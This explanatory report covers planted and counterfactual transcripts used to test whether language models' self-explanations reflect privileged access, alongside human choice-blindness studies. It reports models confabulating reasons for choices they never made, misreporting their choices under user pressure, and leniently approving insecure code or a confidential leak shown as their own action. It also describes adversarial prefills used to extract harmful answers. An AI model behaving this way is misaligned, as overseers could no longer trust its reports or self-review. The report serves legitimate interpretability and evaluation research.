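# Prefilled and counterfactual transcripts as controls for AI self-explanations

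## What is a planted transcript, and why test explanations with one?

A planted transcript is a record of a conversation with a language model (the kind of program behind chat assistants such as Anthropic's Claude) in which someone other than the model has written part of the model's side. A researcher might insert an answer the model never gave, an action it never took or reasoning it never went through, and then ask the model why it did that. Language models can answer questions about their own conduct in fluent, confident prose, and such an answer is called a self-explanation. Researchers plant text to find out how much of a self-explanation could have come from reading the record alone.

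In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers examined the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Claude model, as it added 36 and 59. The model used parallel paths: one estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out the last digit exactly, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done this, it instead described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1, and add the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such text to copy. The forum essay *How I stopped being sure LLMs are just making up their internal experience* reports that later Claude models still gave the schoolbook explanation, but this doesn't show how those models did the sum.

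Claude described a correct way to add two numbers, the one taught in school, but it had not added them that way. Finding the mismatch took a lot of work. The tracing method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, and researchers need a few hours to understand the result even for a prompt of a few dozen words. For most of what a model does, nobody knows the true cause, so nobody can tell whether the explanation is right. With planted text, the experimenter knows the cause because they wrote the text themselves.

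### How planted text enters the context

A chat model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each step, it processes all the text so far, called its context, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats the process. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company whose software runs many openly available models, explains that chat models, like other language models, only "continue a sequence of tokens". The two speakers on the screen are a matter of formatting. Before the model receives anything, the software joins the messages into one sequence, usually with markers that show where the user's turns and the assistant's turns begin. "Assistant" is the name for the model's role.

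Nothing in that sequence records who wrote the words. Claude's service by default keeps no memory between requests, so a developer's program sends the full conversation each time. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* states that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude". A researcher who wants Claude to have recommended a bad investment can therefore write that recommendation into the conversation, and the model receives it in the same form as a reply it produced itself.

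In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) planted text in three places. One of their examples uses a model that consistently picks indie games when asked whether it prefers indie or blockbuster games. The experimenters could write roughly the first 25 words of a reply praising blockbusters, stop mid-sentence and let the model continue. They could do the same with the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Or they could fabricate a complete earlier reply that chose blockbusters and have the user ask for a final answer.

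A prefill is text that someone other than the model places in the assistant's turn, and that the model then treats as the start or the whole of its own output. Anthropic uses the word more narrowly, for a final assistant message that Claude continues. Models newer than Claude 4.5 reject requests that end with such a message, so outside researchers who study the current Claude models have to plant complete earlier turns. A counterfactual transcript is one in which an experimenter changes what the model did and keeps the rest of the record the same.

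### What survives of an earlier act

As a model processes a token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each layer. They encode what the model has worked out about the token in context, and the activations at the latest token determine the probabilities for the next one. Recomputing them for the entire conversation at every step would be slow, so the software stores the results that later tokens need in a key-value cache. This works because a model of this type can use earlier tokens but not later ones, so the activations at any point depend only on the current token and those before it. As Hugging Face's *Caching* explains, a token's representation never changes once the model has processed it.

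When a user asks a model "why did you do that?", all that remains of the act is its text and the activations computed from that text and the conversation before it. If the service has deleted the cached activations, the same model can recompute them from the same text, apart from small rounding differences. The random choice between candidate words leaves no trace except the word selected.

Just before a planted word, the model's activations encode what it was inclined to write next. If the planted word is exactly what the model would have written, every number in the cache is the same as if the model had written it, so the model could not detect the planting by examining itself. If the word clashes with that inclination, the cache contains both the inclination and the planted word, and the model could in principle detect the mismatch at a later step. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in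 Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) makes the related point that a model can only tell its own words from planted ones by estimating how likely it was to produce them in that context.

Models sometimes form something like a plan before they act. Anthropic found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku was given the first line of a rhyming couplet, it had the word "rabbit" active internally before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed that concept, the second line ended in "habit". When they put in the concept "green" instead, the line ended in "green" and did not rhyme. A reader of the finished poem cannot tell when the model settled on the rhyme or what else it had considered.

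*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can use such earlier states when producing later text. The researchers used concept injection on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an openly available model, adding a pattern that stands for a known concept, such as love or programming, to its activations. They added the pattern only while the model processed an opening exchange with fixed wording, then removed it and asked whether someone had injected a concept. Without further explanation in the prompt, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When the prompt included a document explaining how such information might travel through the cache, the probabilities were 39.9% and 0.8%.

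The visible words were identical in both conditions, so an outside reader could not have told them apart. This is decent evidence that the cache can carry information missing from the transcript, and that a model can report on it. It is weaker evidence about ordinary explanations, because the experimenters inserted the pattern, the model needed heavy prompting, and in some conditions the injection also shifted answers to tricky factual questions by up to 25.8 percentage points.

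### What counts as privileged access

When asked "why did you do that?", a model can draw on information available to any reader, such as the request and reply in the transcript and general knowledge of why anyone might reply that way. It can also draw on internal states it formed before the act, such as the planned rhyme. Privileged access means using information about one's own internal states that an outsider with the same transcript does not have.

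The term comes from philosophy. Byrne, in *Introspection and Evidence*, uses the example of an itch. People can find out that they themselves itch in a way that doesn't work for anyone else's itch, where they need to observe behaviour, spot an insect bite or take someone's word. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with hunger. Its definition for language models has two conditions: an observer who knows only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably recover the quantity in question, and the model can because its internal states encode it.

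Being right about oneself is therefore not enough to show introspection. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature, then wakes them, shows them the thermometer and asks whether they have a fever. The person can answer correctly by reading the number, without introspecting. Song and colleagues also require introspection to be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They argue that if a model learns about itself only by reading its own output, developers could get the same information by giving that output to an external evaluator.

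The natural comparison for a planted transcript is an outside reader, either a different model or a person, who judges the same transcript without access to the first model's internal states. Whether the first model's access to those states counts as privileged depends largely on who the outsider is. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that in one experiment on how models weigh their options, the model's access is privileged relative to an observer who sees a single context, but not relative to one who can sample the model's choices repeatedly.

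According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on introspection, whether introspection reaches one's current or immediately past mental life may depend on which theory of introspection one holds. This complicates self-explanation, because the question "Why did you do that?" is about the past. The puzzle is a little more tractable for language models than for people, since the states from the time of the act are still in the cache, or the model can compute them again.

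Researchers disagree about whether models have privileged access at all. *Looking Inward* (2024) argued that some do, because a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the same facts about the first. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats the idea as a hypothesis and lists both positive and negative results.

### The logic of the control

The model did not decide on a planted act, so any motive it reports for that act is invented, however reasonable it sounds. This is confabulation, a sincere-sounding explanation that does not describe what produced the behaviour. The experimenter then asks the same model about its own acts. If it explains both kinds equally easily and confidently, then its ease and confidence are not evidence that it has access to the reasons for its acts, because it shows both even when it made no decision.

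The argument removes only one common reason for believing the explanations, which is that the model sounds as if it knows. Some explanations of genuine acts may still be true, and a model may hold information about its earlier states that the question didn't bring out.

In a hypothetical case, a user asks a model to name a rescued greyhound. The model would most likely have suggested "Biscuit" on its own, but a researcher has written "Tuesday" into its turn. The user then asks the model why it picked that name.

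The model's explanation may be that Tuesday is short, cheerful and easy to call across a field. These are fair reasons to give a dog the name, and anyone who read the exchange could have come up with them, but they have nothing to do with how the name got into the transcript.

It may go further and defend the choice. The user objects that a dog named after a weekday will confuse the neighbours, and the model replies that it went for something odd on purpose and would do so again. Now it has claimed an intention as well as a reason, and the intention is just as fictitious. (Psychologists have played a similar trick on people, under the name of choice blindness.)

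Or the model may reply that it did not mean to say Tuesday, that this looks like a mistake, and that it would suggest Biscuit. This time the model is right, but its answer doesn't show that it checked what it had been about to say. A stranger who read the transcript would also find Tuesday a peculiar name for a greyhound and might well guess that something had gone wrong. Lindsey's definition of introspection excludes such cases, because a model's description of its internal state does not demonstrate introspection if it can be inferred from the model's earlier outputs. Clues can also come from style or formatting. Wang and colleagues found that a mismatch of style made models more likely to flag text as foreign, and that in one set-up Claude Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left in the messages.

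A less conspicuous word makes a harder test. If the researcher plants "Willow", an outside reader can't tell that the model didn't choose it. If a model reliably disowned Willow and still claimed the names it had really chosen, the transcript alone would not explain its accuracy. But Lindsey points out that a model could do this without consulting its earlier state, by working out afresh from the original request what it would have said. An observer who had asked the model the greyhound question a hundred times could make much the same judgement, knowing that it nearly always says Biscuit. And if the researcher happens to plant "Biscuit", a disavowal would be correct only by luck.

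A model that tends to deny choosing things would also score well on all of these planted names. Its answers about Tuesday and Willow mean little until the experimenter knows how often it denies choosing names it did choose.

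## How is the comparison built and scored?

The experimenter asks the same question about unaltered transcripts as about the planted ones, to measure how often the model denies choosing names that it did choose. Ideally, the two sets differ only in who wrote the text. How hard this is to achieve depends on what the experimenter plants.

### What to plant

The simplest thing to plant is a complete earlier reply. The model did not write any of it, and the user has already moved on before the question comes. Wang and colleagues had a language model write such replies, instructing it to take a given position, give brief reasons and sound conversational.

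When a researcher prefills only the opening of an answer, the model writes the rest, so the answer is only partly the model's own. Developers also use this method for ordinary purposes. In an example from Anthropic's *Create a Message*, a user asks a multiple-choice question about the Greek name for the sun, and the developer starts the reply with "The best answer is (" so that Claude has to continue with a letter. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, 2026) used the method to get harmful answers from ten openly available models, with openings tailored to each request and model where possible and "Sure, here is" otherwise. A model that later says it meant such an answer is wrong about how the answer began, but it did write most of it.

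Planted reasoning works in much the same way. Wang and colleagues asked for reasoning that leaned towards one option without reaching a conclusion. Some companies don't let outsiders write into a model's reasoning, so for those models the researchers put imitation reasoning, with its opening tag, in the visible answer. This format can reveal that the text was planted. When Claude Opus 4.5 explained why it had disowned such a response, it nearly always cited the odd structure.

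An experimenter can also insert the whole record of an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a file editor. Wang and colleagues used records from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs for models to fix, and asked each model whether the earlier steps were its own. Records from different models also differ in tools, formatting, length and whether the solution worked. In a more controlled version, they took fixed conversations and replaced one assistant turn with a turn from another source.

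The experimenter can instead leave the assistant's turns unchanged and have the user misdescribe them. Suppose the model named the greyhound Biscuit, and the user asks why it chose Tuesday as the name. The transcript contains the correct name, so a model that defends Tuesday has either overlooked it or gone along with the user. This tests deference at least as much as self-knowledge. Asking the model to choose a name silently would keep the answer out of the transcript, but then the experimenter wouldn't know what it chose either.

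Finally, the planted text can be the model's own. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to describe haggis, and kept the first words of its reply, "Haggis is". They then placed those words at the start of its reply to a request to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. If the model reacts to the planted words, a foreign style can't be the reason. The words may still not fit what the model was about to say, since it might have chosen another food.

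### Ruling out easier explanations

Genuine outputs are the most important control. On the SWE-bench records, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful work along with other models' work. Sometimes no genuine outputs exist for comparison. Wang and colleagues also planted records of serious misconduct, and Claude Opus 4.5 said that 88% of them were not its own. But they had no records of comparable misconduct by Opus 4.5, so they couldn't tell how often it would have disowned genuine ones.

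Genuine outputs have to pass through the same software as planted ones. Otherwise, the model may detect traces of the processing, such as the hidden tags Opus cited.

Disagreement can also be mistaken for recognition. A model that reads "I prefer blockbusters" in its own turn may object because it prefers indie games, without suspecting that someone else wrote the line. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues started with 1,527 low-stakes choices, such as tea or coffee, put each to the model in seven wordings, and kept only those where it made the same choice every time. They then planted arguments both for and against that choice. If a model disowns only the text it disagrees with, its opinions may explain the whole result. The questions were deliberately trivial because a model will disown a planted plan to seize power whether or not it recognises that someone planted it.

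Nguyen and colleagues studied harmful answers, so they had to handle this problem differently. Their main results cover only requests where the prefill changed whether the model refused. This excludes cases where the model would have given the harmful answer anyway and could fairly say "I meant that". But in every remaining pair, one response is a refusal and the other isn't, so anyone who knows that chat models usually refuse such requests could guess which response was forced.

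They also describe a placebo, a harmless prefill of the same length as the harmful one but unrelated to the user's request. If models disowned the placebo as often as the harmful text, they could not be detecting the prefill by its harmfulness. But any reader would notice that the placebo is irrelevant, so a harmless opening that stays on the subject would be a cleaner comparison.

Style needs to be controlled separately from content. To vary only the style, Wang and colleagues took text that the tested model had written on request and had four other models rephrase it, keeping the arguments and rough length. To make planted text harder to spot, they showed the tested model five of its own ordinary responses to imitate while it wrote the text to be planted. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 35% of planted answer openings before this step and none after it.

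The wording of the question can also change the result. Wang and colleagues tried four versions. In the standard one, they told the model that someone might have inserted text and required it to answer "me" or "not me" immediately. In a plainer one, they asked whether the model had written every word in its earlier turns. In a third, they let the model reason first, and in a fourth, they listed signs to look for, such as an unfamiliar voice or a conclusion the model wouldn't reach. Opus was much better at detecting inserted text with either of the last two. But an outside reader could use every sign on the list, so the improvement with that version may only reflect better reading of the transcript.

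### Meaning it and being tampered with

Nguyen and colleagues asked two questions about each response. The first, which they took from Lindsey, was "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The second was "Did anyone tamper with your response?" They counted a reply as claiming the response if the model said it meant the response or denied that anyone had tampered with it. A reply can meet one of these criteria without the other, as the correct answers in four situations show.

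| What happened | Did you mean to say that? | Did anyone tamper? |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave an answer it stands by | Yes | No |
| The model made a slip | No | No |
| Someone planted what the model would have said anyway | Arguably yes | Yes |
| Someone planted what the model would not have said | No | Yes |

Whether a model intended an answer depends on what it was inclined to say, while whether someone tampered with the transcript depends on how the answer got there. A model that calls a planted answer its own mistake is right that it didn't intend the answer but misses the tampering. To suspect tampering, the model also has to consider that someone else can write in its turn, which it may not do unless the question mentions the possibility.

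A model's tendency to agree with the user would also skew the two results in opposite directions, because answering "yes" to the intention question means accepting the response as its own, while answering "yes" to the tampering question means disowning it. The answers to one question therefore can't replace the answers to the other. For instance, Nguyen and colleagues found that several models in Alibaba's Qwen family denied tampering almost every time, whether or not it had happened, but did distinguish tampered responses from untampered ones when asked about intention.

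### Turning answers into numbers

The researchers then have to sort the replies. Wang and colleagues avoided most of the difficulty by allowing only two answers. They also scored separately whether the model returned to its usual choice, which it can do without flagging anything. Nguyen and colleagues let the models reply freely, to keep the conversation realistic and avoid hinting that it was a test. They had GPT-4.1 label 3,000 replies to each question, then trained a small classifier on those labels to sort the rest. For the intention question, the classifier matched the labels on 94.2% of the replies held back from training. Such errors usually make a difference look smaller. If 6% of claims were sorted as denials and 6% of denials as claims, a true difference of 60 percentage points would shrink to about 53.

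The claim rate is the share of outputs in a given condition that the model says it intended or wrote. Nguyen and colleagues subtract one claim rate from another to get the recognition gap:

recognition gap = claim rate on genuine outputs − claim rate on planted outputs

The false positive rate is the share of genuine outputs that the model wrongly disowns. If every reply either claims or disowns, it equals 1 minus the claim rate on genuine outputs. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's success on genuine outputs, which it should claim, and on planted ones, which it should disown:

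balanced accuracy = ½ × [claim rate on genuine outputs + (1 − claim rate on planted outputs)]

Ordinary accuracy would depend on the share of transcripts that were planted. If nine in ten were planted, a model that disowned every transcript would be right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing. When balanced accuracy and the recognition gap are calculated from the same replies, balanced accuracy equals 50% plus half the gap, so the two are not separate pieces of evidence.

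In an invented example, a model claims 90% of its genuine outputs and 30% of planted ones as its own, so its recognition gap is 60 points. Its balanced accuracy is 80%, the average of the 90% of genuine outputs it correctly claims and the 70% of planted ones it correctly disowns.

Another model might claim 65% of genuine outputs and 5% of planted ones. Its gap is also 60 points, but it denies writing 35% of its own outputs. The two models may be equally good at telling the texts apart and differ only in how readily they say "not me", so papers should report both claim rates as well as the gap. Experimenters can also ask for the probability that a turn was planted, as Wang and colleagues did in one experiment, and measure how often a planted turn gets a higher probability than a genuine one. This measure doesn't depend on how readily the model says "not me".

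### What an outside reader would score

A model may produce a gap of 60 points by reading the transcript well, without any self-knowledge. *Can LLMs Introspect?* shows a similar problem in an earlier experiment, where models had to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own activations. A simple classifier that received only the input text did at least as well as the models, so their success did not require access to their own states.

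Planted transcripts need the same kind of baseline. The experimenter gives each transcript to an outside reader and asks whether the model wrote the text in question. In the invented example, the reader attributes 85% of the genuine outputs and 30% of the planted ones to the model.

| | Genuine outputs attributed to the model | Planted outputs attributed to the model | Recognition gap | Balanced accuracy |
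|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 90% | 30% | 60 points | 80% |
| Outside reader | 85% | 30% | 55 points | 77.5% |

Privileged access can explain only the 5 points by which the model beats the reader. If all the judgements are independent, 500 genuine and 500 planted outputs give a 95% margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the true difference could easily be zero. It would take roughly a thousand outputs of each kind to be reasonably confident that a 5-point lead was real.

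Even if the model really does outscore the reader, the reason may be mundane. The model may have more information about its own style and preferences, be better at this sort of puzzle, or work out afresh what it would have said. An experimenter can narrow these possibilities by giving the reader samples of the model's ordinary writing and the same time to reason, and by comparing the model with the best of several readers. Looking at individual transcripts also helps, because two judges with the same score may be right about different ones. If the model does well on the transcripts that every reader gets wrong, its overall lead may understate how much information it has that the readers lack.

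If the model had no lead over the reader, the result would also be inconclusive, because a strong reader might match a weak model that is using some private information.

### What providers allow

These designs work only if companies accept conversations that their models never had. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, models from Claude 4.6 on accept planted replies only as complete earlier turns, while older models still accept prefills.

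Developers have less control over Claude's reasoning. An older Anthropic guide stated that prefilling did not work with extended thinking, the setting in which Claude reasons at length before it answers, even when Claude models otherwise accepted prefills. Developers now receive Claude's reasoning in encrypted blocks, which they send back with the next request so that the model can reuse it. According to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, the service rejects a request if a developer has edited one of these blocks in the latest assistant message.

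From Claude 5.1 on, the service also checks everything that came before a reasoning block. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* guide for developers explains that each block is tied to the instructions, tools and messages that preceded it. If a researcher changes an earlier turn, the request can fail unless the researcher lets the service drop the reasoning that followed. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* help article says the check is meant to prevent distillation, in which outsiders extract a model's reasoning to train another model. It explains that a user could edit the conversation before a block to get Claude to print reasoning that was meant to stay encrypted. The check covers all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and accounts created since 31 August 2026 on several slightly older models.

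This creates a new confound, because the model might tell genuine turns from fabricated ones by the missing reasoning alone. On Claude Fable 5.2, genuine turns will usually come with a block of reasoning, and a fabricated turn can't have one because nobody outside Anthropic can forge it. Removing the reasoning from the genuine turns would make the comparison fair, but it would also take away something the model could have used to explain itself. Counterfactual transcripts have the same problem. If changing an early turn causes later reasoning to disappear, that reasoning has to be removed from the unchanged version too.

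Prefilling can also fail with models from developers other than Anthropic. Wang and colleagues tested 75 combinations of model and hosting company, covering 14 AI developers. They supplied a reply that broke off mid-sentence and checked whether the model continued it. Only 23 combinations passed all three attempts. Eight models, including three from the Claude 4.5 generation, remained after the researchers also required enough stable preferences.

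Researchers can run openly available models themselves and insert any text anywhere in the transcript, including in the model's reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues used only such models, the largest with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), because they also wanted to alter the models' internals. Much of the outside evidence about planted openings and planted reasoning therefore comes from open models or older commercial ones.

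## Do people and models defend choices that were never theirs?

Psychologists have long doubted people's explanations of their own choices. *Verbal Reports on Mental Processes* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a mock consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewer suggested that position had affected their choice, virtually everyone denied it.

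Nisbett and Wilson also discuss experiments by Latané and Darley, who found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when other witnesses are present. The participants insisted that the other witnesses had not influenced them. Latané and Darley then described the experiments to people who hadn't taken part, and these people also expected the witnesses to make no difference. Both groups made the same mistake, as one would expect if they were relying on common sense about how people behave.

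This kind of evidence applies only to groups. Position must have swayed some of the shoppers, but nobody can say which ones. Philosophers dispute what the stocking study shows. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the study are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reach. A shopper may know which pair she prefers without knowing what caused the preference.

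### Swapped faces and reversed opinions

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to get people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the photograph the participant had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% even when counting everything they reported afterwards. The researchers called this choice blindness.

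Some explanations could only have been about the face the participant had not chosen. One participant who had chosen a blonde woman said it was because she had dark hair. Another said "I liked the earrings", although the face they had preferred wore none (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011, *Preference Change through Choice*). Other explanations still reflected the real choice. One participant, holding a picture of a solemn woman, said they had picked her because she smiled.

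Participants also explained three choices that the experimenter had not altered, so the experiment closely resembles a planted transcript with genuine controls. Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between these explanations and those for the altered choices. A confident, detailed explanation therefore did not indicate that the person had made the choice. Johansson and colleagues raise the idea that confabulation is the norm, but only as a radical reading of their results.

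People might keep closer track of their moral opinions than of a preference between two strangers' faces, on which little depends. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with moral statements on a nine-point scale. A slip of paper then came off the questionnaire without their seeing it, which reversed the meaning of two statements. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of email should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted.

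Participants immediately noticed 33.8% of the reversals when the statements were general principles, and 48.6% when they concerned current controversies. Overall, 69% of participants accepted at least one of their two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of their original view. Participants were more likely to notice a reversal when they held a strong opinion, but they still missed 31.4% of the reversals where they had marked the very end of the scale.

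The false choice can also influence later choices. In a follow-up that Johansson, Hall and Chater describe, people chose between the same faces again. They repeated their first choice for 93% of the untouched pairs, but for only 56% of the pairs where the experimenter had swapped the photographs.

### Noticing without saying so

Participants may notice a swap without saying so. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran two computerised versions of the experiment with 64 people and swapped eight of each person's 30 choices. Afterwards, they revealed the trick and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs. With colour photographs, participants reported 56.4% of swaps at the time and 92.1% either then or later. With black-and-white faces, the figures were 59.8% and 71.7%. Participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, widened after both the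 swaps they reported and those they did not.

Some people kept quiet because they thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the program had a fault. Ten people in the photograph experiment never objected. Nine of them thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the swapped picture anyway.

Grassi and colleagues estimate that participants had noticed 65.5% of the swaps they did not report. Most of these came from the colour photographs. With faces, which are closer to the 2005 experiment, participants later identified only 20 of the 68 swaps they had not reported, and they also wrongly picked about 9% of the pairs that had not been swapped. A card trick performed by hand may also be more convincing than a swap on a computer screen. But Johansson and colleagues were certain that most of their participants would have spotted the swaps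 immediately if the task had been to look for them.

If people often notice that a choice wasn't theirs but don't say so, they are less blind to their choices than the early experiments implied. But their explanations are then even less informative, because some of them gave reasons for a choice they knew they had not made.

### The same trick on people who train AI

Developers train chat models partly on the preferences of paid annotators, who read two answers and pick the better one. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the swap on this task with 50 people recruited online, who each judged 20 pairs. For half the pairs, annotators had to justify their choice on a separate page, which showed the chosen answer under a heading saying they had selected it. For four of these pairs per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead. Annotators objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and raised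 no objection to the other 91%.

One annotator compared two answers about why Lucifer is called the "morning star" and picked the one that traced the name to the planet Venus shining at dawn. The next page showed the other answer, which stated that Lucifer is a planet. The annotator praised this answer as specific and accurate.

Wu had language models sort the justifications by the answer they seemed to describe, then checked the results by hand.

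| What the annotator's justification contained | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the chosen answer | 9% |
| Details of the answer they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Details of the swapped answer on the page | 21% |
| Only vague praise that could fit either | 35.5% |

Annotators clearly confabulated, defending the substance of the wrong answer, in only about a fifth of the swaps. In over a third, they described an answer that was no longer on the page. They could not have written those justifications from that page alone, so they were using information that the false record lacked. They may have been remembering the text rather than their reasons, since they had just read both answers.

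Some annotators probably noticed swaps here too without saying so. 40% of them showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine who had flagged none of their four swaps described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Many of the choices may also have been weak or careless, since the annotators agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56.1% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance.

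Wu worries that developers would not notice the damage. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels used to train a small model that scores answers, its accuracy on the standard test fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

### Telling a model that it chose the other answer

For the model version, Wu gave 200 pairs of answers to fifteen models from eight developers, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Each model picked an answer and explained why. If it had picked Response B, the user replied "Great, so you preferred Response A" and asked what made A stronger. The model's own reply stayed in the conversation, so the user was misdescribing a real choice, not one planted in the transcript. In a control condition, the user used the same wording with the correct letter.

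Nine models accepted the false description in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33%. GPT-4o-mini classified the replies, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with it on 95.8% of them. Classification errors could therefore matter for the models near 4%, but they could not explain a rate of 33%.

In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 corrected the user in 99 of 100 cases. Wu gives an example of a failure to correct the user. The model had chosen Response B because the response tried to move the conversation towards practical steps, and had called Response A unhelpful and repetitive. When the user said it had chosen A, the model praised A as focused and relevant and complained that B went off on a confusing tangent.

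The nine accurate models didn't need any self-knowledge. The conversation contained the letter they had chosen and several sentences in its favour, so any outside reader could have corrected the user.

Wu then repeated the test but had the models give only a letter in their first turn, with no explanation. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of the false description rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, and three other models also became significantly more likely to accept it. Wu takes this as evidence that such models detect the mismatch by matching text. If DeepSeek-R1 had kept track of its choice in some other way, removing the written explanation should have made little difference.

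This is a reasonable reading of DeepSeek-R1's result, but there are others. The letter was still there and contradicted the user, but a lone letter may be weak grounds for correcting someone. The model may also have taken the question as a request to argue for A. Wu also removed the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 writes before answering. If that reasoning had determined the choice, the model may have had very little left to consult.

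Six models rejected the false description almost every time, even when their earlier reply was reduced to a letter. Wu suggests that they went back to the two original answers, and they could then have worked out again which was better. They may equally have just read the letter, or even used activations from the moment of choice. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, but it shows that the six models did not depend on their written reasons. The conclusion in Wu's abstract, that detection relies on "shallow text matching", is therefore too broad. Another model became less likely to accept the false description when its explanation was removed.

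Wu also found that models were more likely to accept the false description when their original preference was weak. Wu counted a preference as weak if the model had picked the answer that human annotators had rejected, which is not a direct measure of strength. In those cases, the user credited the model with the answer the annotators preferred, so a model that compared the two answers again might have had good reason to switch.

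### Changing its mind is different from misreporting

A model may also accept a false description simply to please the user. To separate the two effects, Wu ran another condition in which the user described the model's choice correctly but disagreed with it, saying that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. Across thirteen models, the median rate of giving way was 91.4%. (Wu excluded two models because a coding error had mixed the false description with the pressure.)

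Models that reliably corrected a false account of what they had chosen mostly abandoned the choice when the user disagreed with it. Wu points out that they had evidently not lost track of the choice. A model can also change its mind and still report its earlier choice accurately, for example by replying "I chose B, but you're right that A is better." If it instead explains why it chose A, it has misreported what it did. An experiment that counted both replies as acceptance would make self-reports look much less reliable than they are.

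The calm condition may still involve some pressure. The user sounds pleased and the question assumes that the model made the false choice, so the model has to interrupt a friendly exchange to correct the mistake. Models may sometimes accept the choice out of politeness, much as some people in choice blindness experiments noticed the swaps but didn't mention them.

### Kinder judgements of one's own choices

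Even a model that knows what it chose may give a slanted account of it. People tend to remember and describe the options they chose more favourably than the ones they rejected, a tendency psychologists call choice-supportive bias. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, looked for the same bias in 19 models. A model chose between two candidates, each with a random mix of good, bad and neutral traits. A second agent then received the candidates and the decision, and interpreted the neutral traits. GPT-4o scored how favourable each interpretation was, from −5 to 5.

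All 19 models put a negative slant on the rejected candidate's neutral traits, and most were neutral or favourable towards the chosen one. In a separate test, Zhuang and colleagues changed "was chosen" to "was chosen by you". The average score for the chosen candidate rose from 2.30 to 3.50, and the score for the rejected one fell from −1.6 to −2.3. The paper gives a standard error of 2.09 for the 2.30, which means the rise could easily be chance. If 2.09 is actually a standard deviation over the usual 50 runs, the rise is unlikely to be chance. A comparison group of 284 people, most of them university-educated, scored the chosen candidate 2.11 and the rejected one −2.17, so the bias is not unique to models.

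*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran et al., 2025) found that a model tended to stick to an earlier answer it could see, but this tendency largely disappeared when the researchers told it the answer came from a different model.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) changed where a piece of work appeared, whereas the experiments above changed what the model read about who had made a choice. Ten models rated the same code or action, placed either in a user's message or in the assistant's own turn. Models often rated it as safer or more correct in their own turn. In one setting, they were five times more likely to approve insecure code that a hidden instruction had led them to write. In an email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a leak of confidential documents a risk score of 9 or 10 out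 of 10 when a user presented it, and 0 when it appeared as Claude's own action.

The bias also made models worse at finding mistakes. When code a model had written appeared in a user's message, the model rated a randomly chosen working piece above a randomly chosen faulty one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the code was in the model's own previous turn, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated the code in a single reply.

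Models often did not show the same leniency toward planted work. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code, the figure stayed at 99% even when the code appeared in Claude's own turn. Seven of the ten models judged essays they had not written more harshly when the essays were presented as their own. The leniency did persist in some tests, including one on risky computer use where all the actions were planted. But an experimenter who studies only planted work could badly underestimate how leniently a model treats its real work.

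Since the model and the code were the same in both positions, the bias can't simply come from the model missing the same flaws when it judges the code as when it wrote it. Khullar and colleagues conclude that models recognise their own answers in some way. An outside reader who knew the model's style might also recognise them. Models also claim successful agent records as their own more readily than failed ones, so they may judge authorship partly by quality.

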